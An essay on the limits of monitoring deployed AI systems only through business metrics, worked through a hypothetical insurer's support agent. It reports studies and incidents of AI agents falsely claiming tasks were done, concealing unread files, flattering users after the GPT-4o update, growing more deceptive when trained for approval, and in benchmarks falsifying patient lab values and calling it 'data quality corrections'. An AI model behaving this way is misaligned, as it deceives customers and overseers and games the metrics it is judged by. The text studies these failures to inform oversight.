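# Outcome-only monitoring of AI systems and the risks it misses

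## What outcome-only monitoring is and why organizations adopt it

Outcome-only monitoring is a policy under which staff collect or review data from a running AI system only if it maps to a business result, meaning commercial or operational success. The system records this data, called telemetry, automatically. It includes inputs, outputs, calls to other programs, and errors. Organizations measure business results with metrics such as sales or the share of support cases resolved, often called key performance indicators (KPIs).

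A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to handle 1,000,000 support conversations a month. The agent can look up policies, answer questions and file claims. It resolves 80% of conversations, and that rate varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, or 5,000 conversations. If conversations were independent, chance alone would move the rate by only about 0.04 points, so nearly all of the variation comes from real changes in what customers need, caused by events such as storms, renewals and holidays. Under outcome-only monitoring, the insurer puts the resolution rate on its dashboard but has no KPI that would justify logging which customer files the agent opened.

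### How practitioners state the rule

Advice to focus on outcomes is easy to find. SaiKrishna Koorapati, a software engineering leader writing as a guest in VentureBeat, tells companies to define a measurable business goal first, such as deflecting 15% of billing calls, and then to "design telemetry around that outcome" instead of around a model's accuracy score. He describes an unnamed bank whose loan-sorting model did very well on benchmarks. Six months later, auditors found that it had misrouted 18% of critical cases, without a single alert or trace. The example supports both monitoring real-world results and keeping traces, and Koorapati recommends both. He advises companies to log every prompt template and retrieved document, keep the results of safety filters, verify at least 95% of answers for factual accuracy, test weekly for drift (a gradual change in inputs or behavior) and send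 high-risk cases to a person.

*LLM Observability Explained*, a guide by Kidd and Kulkarni from the monitoring vendor Splunk, likewise recommends KPIs "that tie to business outcomes". Its sample KPIs include response time and cost per answer, but also the number of responses that a moderation filter flagged and a score for how closely answers match trusted documents. The guide also recommends monitoring for bias, malicious prompts and drift, and keeping full audit trails.

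The large cloud providers give similar advice. *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents* (Fateh and Liu, 2026), a Google Cloud article, groups its measures under reliability, adoption and business value. It suggests starting with reliability, which a second model can help to measure by auditing the agent's step-by-step logs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends tracking KPIs along four dimensions and setting alerts for unusual patterns to catch a slow decline that fixed thresholds miss.

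None of this advice means discarding a signal because it has no KPI. Three different rules are described with nearly the same slogan, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens to the insurer's file-access log under each.

- Under the strict rule, every signal must map to a business metric. This is outcome-only monitoring proper, and the insurer does not keep the log.
- Under the outcome-first rule, the insurer starts from business metrics and may then add other signals. It can keep the log, perhaps at a lower priority. All four guides fit here.
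- Under the decision rule, every signal must inform a decision. The insurer keeps the log if someone can say what they would do about a suspicious entry, such as withdrawing the agent's access to customer files.

The criticism of outcome-only monitoring applies mainly to the strict rule. The outcome-first rule fails if organizations never add the later signals, and the decision rule fails if they start to read "decision" as "commercial decision" without noticing, but neither rule has to fail this way. The strict rule probably comes more from people shortening advice than from the advice itself. For example, a budget owner who remembers "start with outcomes" might ask which KPI a log serves, get no answer and cut the log.

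An auditor also needs to check what a policy counts as a business metric. Kidd and Kulkarni's list is broad enough to include moderation flags, so even the strict rule allows many safety signals under it, whereas it would allow almost none if the list were three revenue figures.

### The case for the rule

Much of the appeal of outcome-only monitoring comes from experience with too many alerts. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* is a chapter on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. It distinguishes symptoms, such as slow responses, from causes, such as an overloaded processor, and advises spending much more effort on catching symptoms. It also recommends sending a page, an urgent alert that interrupts an engineer at work or at home, only when it calls for an action that requires thought. People can respond with urgency only a few times a day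 before they tire, and when pages come too often they start to skim them and miss real ones.

The engineers who ran Bigtable, a storage service inside the company, learned this directly. They had set their performance target on the average speed of a test client, and the slowest 5% of requests dragged that average down. Engineers got emails when the service was close to missing the target and pages when it missed it. They spent so much time sorting alerts that they often missed the problems that did affect users. The team temporarily loosened the target, basing it on the response time that 75% of requests stayed within, and turned off the email alerts. These changes gave the team time to fix the underlying faults.

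Alert fatigue is a good argument against noisy alerts but a weaker one against collecting data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026) divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. Alert fatigue is a problem at the notify stage. A strict outcome-only rule acts two stages earlier, at observe, and so removes evidence that people would later need to analyze a fault. Google's engineers call measurements from inside a system essential for debugging and describe monitoring from the outside as "fairly useless" for imminent problems. They ban alerts about things that merely look odd, except in some narrow security auditing. Google Cloud advises alerting only for symptoms, but says this never means turning monitoring off.

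The chapter does contain a form of the decision rule. Signals that no dashboard or alert uses are candidates for removal, and so is any monitoring setup that a team rarely uses, which for some teams means less than once a quarter. This is sensible for a website, but at the insurer it would make a monitor for a yearly event a candidate for removal, however serious the event.

Cost is also a fair argument for monitoring only outcomes. If a person needed two minutes to read one of the insurer's conversations, reading all of them would take more than 33,000 hours a month, the full-time work of roughly 200 people. Storage and automated checks cost money too. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), found that one in five respondents' organizations were already limiting their use of AI because of its operating costs. Money to store and score more logs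 would come from the same budget.

Some statistically significant changes don't matter to anyone. Suppose the share of the insurer's conversations that mention hail rises from 1.0% to 1.1% because of a hailstorm. With a million conversations, the sampling error on that share is about 0.01 percentage points, so a standard test would flag the rise with near certainty. Nine of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report difficulty separating drift from seasonal variation and noise. According to their review, people can judge whether a detectable change is important by looking at business outcomes. Anyone who proposes a drift alarm should be able to explain why the drift would matter, beyond its statistical significance.

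A business result can also correct a technical metric that makes a system look better than it is. Fateh and Liu give the example of an agent that costs $0.10 per run but fails half the time, so each successful task costs $0.20.

Finally, managers want to know whether the system pays, and McKinsey's *From promise to impact* reports that a surprisingly large number of companies cannot say with much confidence. In surveys, organizations that measure business results also tend to report better ones. McKinsey's *The state of AI* surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024 and asked about 12 practices for adopting generative AI. Tracking well-defined KPIs was the practice most strongly associated with an effect on earnings, though fewer than one in five respondents said their organizations did it. In the 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 "high performers", respondents who credited AI with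 at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. These respondents were twice as likely as the other 1,429 to report defined processes for measuring AI's impact.

These are correlations between answers from the same people, and a company that already earns money from AI has more reason to track those earnings. More importantly for monitoring policy, neither survey compared organizations that track only KPIs with organizations that also track other things. The high performers in 2026 also reported working on more AI risks than everyone else, including unauthorized or unintended actions by AI systems. At most, their habits support the outcome-first rule.

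### From internal state to later harm

How much a business metric can reveal depends on its place in a chain of events. The chain starts with the system's internal state: the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and whatever the model computes while producing an answer. That state leads to actions, such as messages and calls to other software. Each action has an immediate result, such as a new claim in an insurer's database. The organization adds up thousands of these results to get a business metric. Harm may come later, sometimes to people who were never counted in the metric.

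Suppose the insurer's agent tells a customer that it has filed a storm-damage claim when the filing failed. The telemetry contains the failed call, and the insurer has no claim on record. The customer leaves content, so the conversation counts as resolved and slightly raises the resolution rate. Weeks later the deadline passes and the customer loses the payout.

The other basic terms of monitoring each have a place on this chain.

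| Term | Meaning | Place on the chain, with an instance at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Latent risk | A fault or tendency already present in a system that has not yet caused visible harm | Internal state: the agent tends to report success without checking |
| Capability drift | A change after approval in what a deployed system can or will do, whether from a new model, prompt, tool or permission | Internal state: an update gives the agent the power to issue refunds |
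| Transcript | The stored record of one AI session, including its actions and, where available, its written reasoning | Actions: one customer's conversation with every tool call in it |
| Deception signal | Evidence that a system's account of what it did or knows differs from the record | Actions: the message "claim filed" beside a log of a failed filing |
| Rare behavior | Conduct so infrequent that averages and small samples are unlikely to show it | Actions: something the agent does in ten conversations out of a million |
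| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not | Immediate result: the agent emails a medical file to the wrong address and the message bounces |
| A/B test | A trial that gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results | Usually the business metric: two versions of the agent, two resolution rates |
| Goodhart's law | A measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone pushes people or systems to improve it | The step from results to business metric: engineers tune the agent to close conversations, solved or not |
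| Leading indicator | A measure of the conditions or safeguards on which future harm depends | Ahead of the harm: the share of filings that the agent confirms before reporting them |
| Lagging indicator | A measure of harm or failure that has already happened | Later harm: complaints that the insurer has upheld |

Telemetry mostly records actions and immediate results. It also records some of the internal state, such as version numbers and permissions, but tendencies are harder to log. Naveed and colleagues note that staff who watch only an agent's final response can miss pointless loops, invalid tool calls, or an unsafe action that led to a correct answer. The resolution rate is measured one step after that response and is also an average. Google's engineers warn about averages even for something as simple as speed, because a web service with a mean response time of 100 milliseconds can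 easily take five seconds to answer 1% of its requests, a share that would equal 10,000 of the insurer's conversations each month.

The resolution rate is hard to classify as an indicator. Like a leading indicator, it arrives before the harm, but it measures neither a safeguard nor a condition on which the harm depends. In the case of the storm claim, it moved in the wrong direction. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model did well in A/B tests but turned out to flatter users.

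### The state of practice

An organization that wants to watch more than business metrics has little settled practice to copy. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
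- human factors: whether its outputs are good and people can understand what it does
- security: whether it is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Commercial success is not one of the six categories. The insurer's resolution rate would count as functionality, or perhaps human factors, so tracking only that rate would leave at least four categories unmonitored. One of those is security, where the NIST staff include detecting deceptive behavior.

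The categories came from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The report puts total participation at over 250, although its attendance figures for the separate workshops (33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting) add up to 216. NIST staff drafted categories from an initial 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and revised them after participants criticized them. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements, working from notes because nobody had recorded the sessions. The report carefully catalogs what practitioners and researchers talk about, but it does not rank the categories by danger. The papers it reviews go up to June 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents.

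Participants agreed that monitoring was needed but agreed much less on how to do it. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one of them said. Others named cost, competitive pressure, Goodhart's law, and the streetlight effect (the habit of searching where data is already available) as obstacles. The available data is usually business metrics.

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources, 37 of them academic and 57 from gray literature such as preprints, technical reports and product websites. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model's outputs, the agent's steps, the computing infrastructure, and the application and business. No source describes monitoring across all five layers, though eight cover four.

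There is even less evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Much of the gap comes from product websites, which make up 39 of the 94 sources. Vendors tend to publish how many customers they have rather than how many faults their tool caught. Eight of the nine live evaluations come from the 24 academic papers that present an approach, and only one comes from the 54 gray sources. Most of the material on generative AI and agents is gray, so the evidence is weakest for systems like the insurer's.

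This leaves someone who wants more telemetry with little proof that it will prevent harm. But the lack of proof does not justify the strict rule, which depends on people being able to link a technical signal to a business result. Ten of the reviewed sources report difficulty doing this. Three offer partial help, mainly dashboards and simple frameworks, but nobody has a settled way to separate a model's effect from market shifts, seasons and the organization's own interventions. A signal at the insurer could matter a great deal and still fail the strict rule because no one had traced its effect on the resolution rate.

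## Checking whether a business metric can reveal a given hazard

Under the strict rule, someone who wants to keep a log has to show that it affects a business metric. An auditor can reverse the burden of proof and ask the dashboard's defenders to show that its metrics would reveal the hazards the organization is worried about. Rough estimates are enough for a first pass.

### Listing hazards and asking four questions

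The people who list the hazards should start without looking at the dashboard. Otherwise they may think only of hazards that its metrics can reveal. This is the streetlight effect, one of the obstacles that Rao and colleagues heard about at the NIST workshops. It is named after an old joke about a man who drops his keys in a dark park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. At the insurer, a team that began with the resolution rate would think of ways the agent could leave customers without help, but might never think of it opening the wrong customer's file.

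News reports have a similar bias, and one workshop participant remarked that known incidents depend heavily on news coverage. A better starting point is a list of what the system can do. The insurer's agent looks up policies, answers questions and files claims. The team can write down how each task might go wrong and guess how often.

For each hazard and each metric, the auditor then asks four questions:

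1. Would the metric move if the hazard occurred?
2. Would it move in the direction that staff read as bad?
3. How large would the movement be compared with the metric's normal variation?
4. Would it come soon enough for someone to prevent most of the harm?

A metric that passes on all four counts is still of little use if nobody can trace a change in it to its cause. A fall in the resolution rate could come from a storm, a slow database or a new model. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, and 31 of them reported trouble locating a fault among connected components, the most commonly reported challenge. The auditor should note which records would let staff find the cause.

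Researchers who study A/B tests ask similar questions. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (Richardson, Zito and colleagues, 2023) names two key properties of a metric, sensitivity (the ability to detect a real effect) and directionality (whether the metric moves the right way), and reports a trade-off between them.

Past experiments can replace some of the guesswork. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) checked metrics at ShareChat, a short-video company, against hundreds of past experiments. It counted false alarms in experiments comparing two identical versions, misses in experiments on changes that should have had an effect, and sign errors, where a metric significantly favored the worse version. The insurer could similarly look up when ten known faults occurred and check how each metric changed. This would overstate how well the metrics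 detect faults, because people are more likely to have discovered the faults that moved a metric.

### Comparing the shift with normal variation

The size of the movement depends on how often the behavior occurs and what each case does to the metric:

**expected shift = rate of the behavior × effect on the metric per case**

Dividing the shift by the metric's standard deviation shows how it compares with ordinary ups and downs. Suppose the insurer's agent starts to give false confirmations, telling customers that it has completed a request when it has not, in one of every 1,000 conversations. Assume for now that each case turns a resolved conversation into an unresolved one. The resolution rate normally varies by 0.5 percentage points, so the calculation runs as follows:

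- Expected shift: 0.001 × (−1) = −0.001, or −0.1 percentage points
- Shift compared with variation: 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations
- Months needed to detect it: (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 196

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting movements in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) gives the formula for comparing two groups, which has an extra factor of 2 because both averages are uncertain. The insurer's version omits that factor because it assumes staff know the normal rate exactly.

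The answer is 196 months, or more than 16 years, and the agent would mislead 1,000 customers in each of those months. A reviewer who read 3,000 random transcripts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

This calculation optimistically assumes a known baseline. If the insurer had only two years of earlier data, no amount of later data would be enough, because the uncertainty in the two-year average is about 0.1 points, as large as the shift. The calculation also treats months as independent, but neighboring months are often similar. When they are, each month adds less information and the wait grows. Analysts could shorten the wait to 49 months if they could halve the unexplained variation by adjusting for storms, renewals and holidays. But if the agent has given false confirmations since launch, they are part of the baseline and the rate never shifts.

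An A/B test removes much of the seasonal noise, because both versions face the same storms. By Chou's formula, the insurer would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.16 ÷ 0.001², or about 2.5 million conversations for each version, where 0.16 is the variance of a yes-or-no result that is "yes" 80% of the time. That would take five months of the insurer's entire traffic, which is much less than 16 years, but the test works only if one version gives false confirmations and the other does not. Netflix, where Chou works, has a similar problem with customer retention, because most changes to a digital product affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the difference.

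An auditor can also reverse the calculation to find the smallest problem that a metric would reliably reveal. For the insurer's resolution rate, that is a shift of 1.4 points, or 14,000 conversations, within one month. Over a year, it is about 0.4 points, or 4,000 conversations a month.

An outage passes this test easily. If the agent went down for a full day, the insurer would lose about 27,000 resolutions, and the monthly rate would fall by 2.7 points, more than five standard deviations. In a one-hour outage, the insurer would lose only about 1,100 resolutions, roughly the number of false confirmations in a month. The outage would still be obvious on an hourly chart because all the losses would fall in the same hour, while false confirmations are spread over the month.

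The assumed rate of one in 1,000 is probably low. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analyzed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. In 616 of them, about 6%, the agent claimed success although the task had failed, for example by announcing a refund that was not in the database. These were benchmark tasks, so the rate may not carry over to real customers.

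Newer models make false reports too, at least in other kinds of work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

If 6% of the insurer's conversations ended in a false confirmation, the problem would be large enough to detect if it lowered the rate, which it might not. A fall of six points is 12 standard deviations, and staff would see it within a month.

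### Checking the direction

The calculation assumed that a false confirmation counts as an unresolved conversation, but under a common definition it would count as resolved, as the storm-damage claim did. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains how the software company Intercom counts resolutions by Fin, its support agent. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. It counts even if the customer leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and brings in a person.

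An honest agent would have admitted that the filing failed and passed the customer to a human, which Intercom would not normally count as a resolution. The false confirmation therefore adds a resolution, so the effect per case becomes +1 instead of −1 and the insurer's resolution rate rises by up to 0.1 points.

This rise is as hard to detect as the fall would have been, and anyone who noticed it would think it was good news. If staff then tuned the agent to raise the rate further, they would make the problem worse, an example of Goodhart's law.

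Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation, but the insurer's customer learns of the problem weeks later and may well phone instead. A 2026 post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, reports finding no discussion of this case.

### The insurer's dashboard as a table

An audit of three of the insurer's metrics might look like this. The entries are rough judgments that a real insurer would replace with its own estimates. "Too small" includes cases where the metric would not move at all.

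| Hazard | Resolution rate | Complaints | Payments to customers | Records needed to find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes down for a day | **Visible:** falls 2.7 points | **Too late:** most arrive after the outage | **Too small:** customers file a day later | Error logs |
| The agent gives false confirmations in 1 of 1,000 conversations | **Wrong direction:** may rise 0.1 points | **Too late:** customers find out after weeks | **Wrong direction:** unfiled claims cost nothing | Transcripts and the claims database |
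| The agent opens unrelated customers' files in 100 conversations a month | **Too small:** no effect | **Too small:** customers do not know | **Too small:** no effect | File-access log |
| After an update, the agent grants thousands of unjustified refunds a month | **Wrong direction:** pleased customers leave | **Wrong direction:** fewer people complain | **Visible:** refunds rise | Version history and tool calls |

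The rows matter more than the columns, because a visible change in one metric may be enough to reveal a hazard. The outage and the refunds each visibly affect one metric, but the false confirmations and the opened files visibly affect none, so the insurer could watch all three metrics closely and still miss those two hazards. The table shows only how easily staff could notice each hazard, not how much the hazard matters. A single opened medical file may do more damage than an hour of downtime.

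### What better business metrics would fix

Defenders of outcome-only monitoring can reply that the insurer just needs better business metrics, and for some hazards they would be right.

Measuring resolution rates separately for each kind of conversation can make a small shift much larger. Suppose 50,000 of the insurer's monthly conversations are about filing a claim, and all 1,000 false confirmations occur there, making up 2% of that group. If each one counted as unresolved, and the group's rate normally varied by 1.5 points, staff could detect the fall in about five months instead of 196. But they would have to pick the right group. If they ran the same test on 100 groups every month, they would get about five false alarms a month by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a standard way to limit false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test, would increase the detection time to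 about 11 months.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue similarly for checking groups of patients separately, because overall performance can hide a decline among some of them. They want hospitals to use tests with stated error rates and to decide in advance how large a decline is acceptable. They also call finding the worst-affected group an open problem, even for predictive models, which are simpler to score than chatbots. At the insurer, even a finer breakdown would show the failure as an improvement if false confirmations count as resolved, because they raise the resolution rate for claim filings by as much as two points.

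Complaints usually rise when customers are misled. If the insurer received 2,000 complaints a month, with a standard deviation of 200, and one in ten misled customers complained, the extra 100 complaints would take about 31 months to detect in the total. Sorting complaints by subject would make the increase much easier to detect. A category for "the agent said it was done, but there is no record" might normally be almost empty, so 100 entries would stand out in the month they arrived. That would be too late for those customers but could protect many later ones, so an insurer without this category should probably add it before trying anything more elaborate.

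Complaints depend on people noticing that something went wrong and reporting it. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they do not know they can. One workshop participant expected automated surveys to get either no answers or answers only from unhappy users. *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide from Fin, a vendor that sells its own quality score, puts the response rate for satisfaction surveys at about 2–8% of conversations.

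The guide also recommends asking how many "resolved" conversations customers reopen within 24 or 48 hours. This helps catch bad answers that customers spot quickly, but most of the insurer's misled customers would return after that window.

Refund totals work well for unjustified refunds. If the agent wrongly refused refunds instead, the total would fall and look like a saving.

A vendor can also have an AI model read each conversation and judge whether the agent solved the problem. As the Fin guide points out, this creates a conflict of interest when the model is the vendor's own and the customer pays per resolution. The judge may also be easy to fool. Advani tested how well five models detect false success, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job. Giving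 them the full task specification did not raise the best score, though newer models may do better.

Combining metrics makes small shifts easier to detect. At ShareChat, Jeunen and colleagues combined daily active users, engaged users and time spent, and missed 35% fewer real effects after correcting for the extra tests. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) calls top-level business metrics "typically delayed and insensitive" and builds new ones from short-term signals. In the best case, these metrics needed only 12% of the usual sample. The same reduction would cut the insurer's 196 months to about 24.

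However, both projects judge a metric largely by how well it agrees with the company's main business metric. If the insurer built a new metric to agree with its resolution rate, false confirmations would still look like an improvement, and they would do so sooner.

To check for false confirmations, the insurer can use a simpler method than any of these. It can compare the number of messages in which the agent says it filed a claim with the number of new claims in the database, and investigate any difference. In Advani's data, false success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. Independent checks may therefore help, but telecom was the only such setting, so something else about its tasks may explain the gap.

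The insurer's business records contain nothing comparable to count for the opened files. Customers do not notice, payments do not change, and the evidence would be in a file-access log, which the insurer does not keep.

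## When the business metric improves as behavior gets worse

False confirmations raise the insurer's resolution rate, so managers who watched only the dashboard would mistake the increase for progress. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, engineers added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward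 signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launch, offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The only warning came from some of the experts who talk with each new model before release, who said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

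OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague impression, and it launched because of positive user signals. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its postmortem, OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call" and promises to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

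*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI tested several candidate updates on users, and a version known internally as HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The postmortem mentions "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests measure but does not say that return rates rose.

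The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. If the employees are right, though, the people who approved the launch overruled a specific complaint, which is harder to excuse than overruling a general sense that something was wrong.

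The reporting also makes the rollback look less complete. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and released in late March, was also too sycophantic. They report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. In March, company leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had. At that time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

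The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized, and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can hardly explain most of these cases, and a collection of cases cannot show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. But the cases show the kind of harm a company could miss while its return rate was rising.

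### How Goodhart's law explains the result

Users press thumbs-up for pleasant answers as well as correct ones. If different versions of a model all flatter users about equally, differences in their ratings mostly reflect how useful they are. Once engineers train the model to earn high ratings, it changes in whatever way raises them most easily. Flattery may be easier to learn than accuracy, in which case ratings rise without a matching rise in usefulness, as Goodhart's law predicts.

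OpenAI used ratings to train the model, then used an A/B test that also counted ratings to help decide whether to launch it. The test was therefore a poor check on the training, because a model that had learned to please users could be expected to please them in the test as well.

The same thing could happen at the insurer if it chose between two versions of its agent by resolution rate:

| | Version A | Version B |
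|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the agent solves the problem | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Conversations that end in a false confirmation | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Resolution rate on the dashboard | 80.1% | 81.5% |

Version B solves fewer problems and misleads 20 times as many customers, but it scores 1.4 points higher on the business metric. An A/B test would need only about 12,800 conversations per version to detect that difference, less than a day of the insurer's traffic.

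An auditor should therefore separate metrics that a harm does not affect from metrics that it raises, because they need different remedies. Wrongly opened files do not affect the resolution rate, so the insurer can add a file-access log and keep using the rate for other purposes. False confirmations raise the rate because they count as resolutions. A log would help staff find them, but engineers trying to raise the rate would keep producing more. The insurer would also have to stop counting false confirmations as resolutions, or stop choosing versions by their resolution rate.

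OpenAI had both kinds of problem. Its offline evaluations did not detect sycophancy, and its user metrics probably rose with it. A hazard that a metric misses can also start to improve that metric. If the insurer's agent began to resolve more conversations by looking through other customers' files, the resolution rate would rise along with the privacy violations.

Return rates are especially ambiguous because a rise could come from a more useful product or from more dependent users. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But OpenAI and MIT researchers had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people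 may use chatbots more.

### Training models to win over an audience

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the user ratings contributed. An experiment can isolate the effect of training for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

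For each item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different biography, chose the one they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winners. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about 1,024 new items for false claims and other faults.

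The clearest result came from Qwen on social media. After training with the second method, it beat its original version in 57.5% of comparisons, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49.

The sales result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 14% increase, Llama won 55.9% of comparisons, and its share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. That is about three more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be due to chance.

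In one case, Llama's social media posts became more popular after training, and disinformation in them fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts. On average, misleading pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

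The simulated audience is the most artificial part of the design. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal carried over to them. But the simulated customers couldn't look up a product, return it or leave a bad review, as real customers can. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can increase deception, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this will happen.

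### Giving an agent a target

A company can also pressure an agent without training it, by writing a target into its instructions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated workplaces in which an agent has a KPI and a set of ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One model decided that these results might be data entry errors, replaced all 25 with lower numbers and reported that it had applied "data quality corrections", which would look like good performance on a dashboard that counted invitations.

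Twelve models attempted each scenario twice, once with instructions that ordered the agent to reach the target and once with instructions that only described what would happen if it did. Misconduct rates ranged from 0% in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models misbehaved in at least a quarter of their runs. The softer wording made little difference, since in the 473 pairs where both runs were valid, agents broke a constraint in 34% of runs when ordered to reach the target and 29% when only given a reason to.

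When Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the 11 that had misbehaved rated at least 82% of their bad runs as unethical, so failure to understand the rules was often not the problem. Newer models misbehaved less than their predecessors in five model families and more in four.

These rates are weak evidence of how often deployed agents break rules, and Li and colleagues warn against using them that way. They designed the scenarios to create a conflict, and a panel of AI models judged the results without human checks. Small changes in context also had large effects. Agents manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal with similar tools. Because every scenario included a KPI, the benchmark cannot measure how much of the misconduct the KPI caused.

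A newer benchmark, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), does compare runs with and without pressure. It placed agents in seven simulated organizations and gave them 97 kinds of task that they could complete only by breaking a rule. One rule, for example, protected an insurance-style claim on hold for a fraud review. In 32.2% of runs without special pressure, 12 open models broke rules that they had found in internal documents. The rate rose to 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to see the task through and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early.

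In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. About half of the added violations came before any reminder, so the opening instructions to finish were enough to cause them. When the user stated the same rule in the request, agents under pressure broke it in only 8.5% of runs, which suggests that the insurer should put its most important rules in the agent's instructions as well as in a manual.

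This setting is artificial too. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so an agent could follow the rules only by stopping. Most office tasks can be finished honestly, so real violation rates should be much lower, and the 11-point increase is more informative than either rate. The test also applied pressure through an instruction to finish, without a KPI. But a company that tracked completed tasks would have counted the violations as successes and the rule-abiding runs as failures.

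### Which harms users notice

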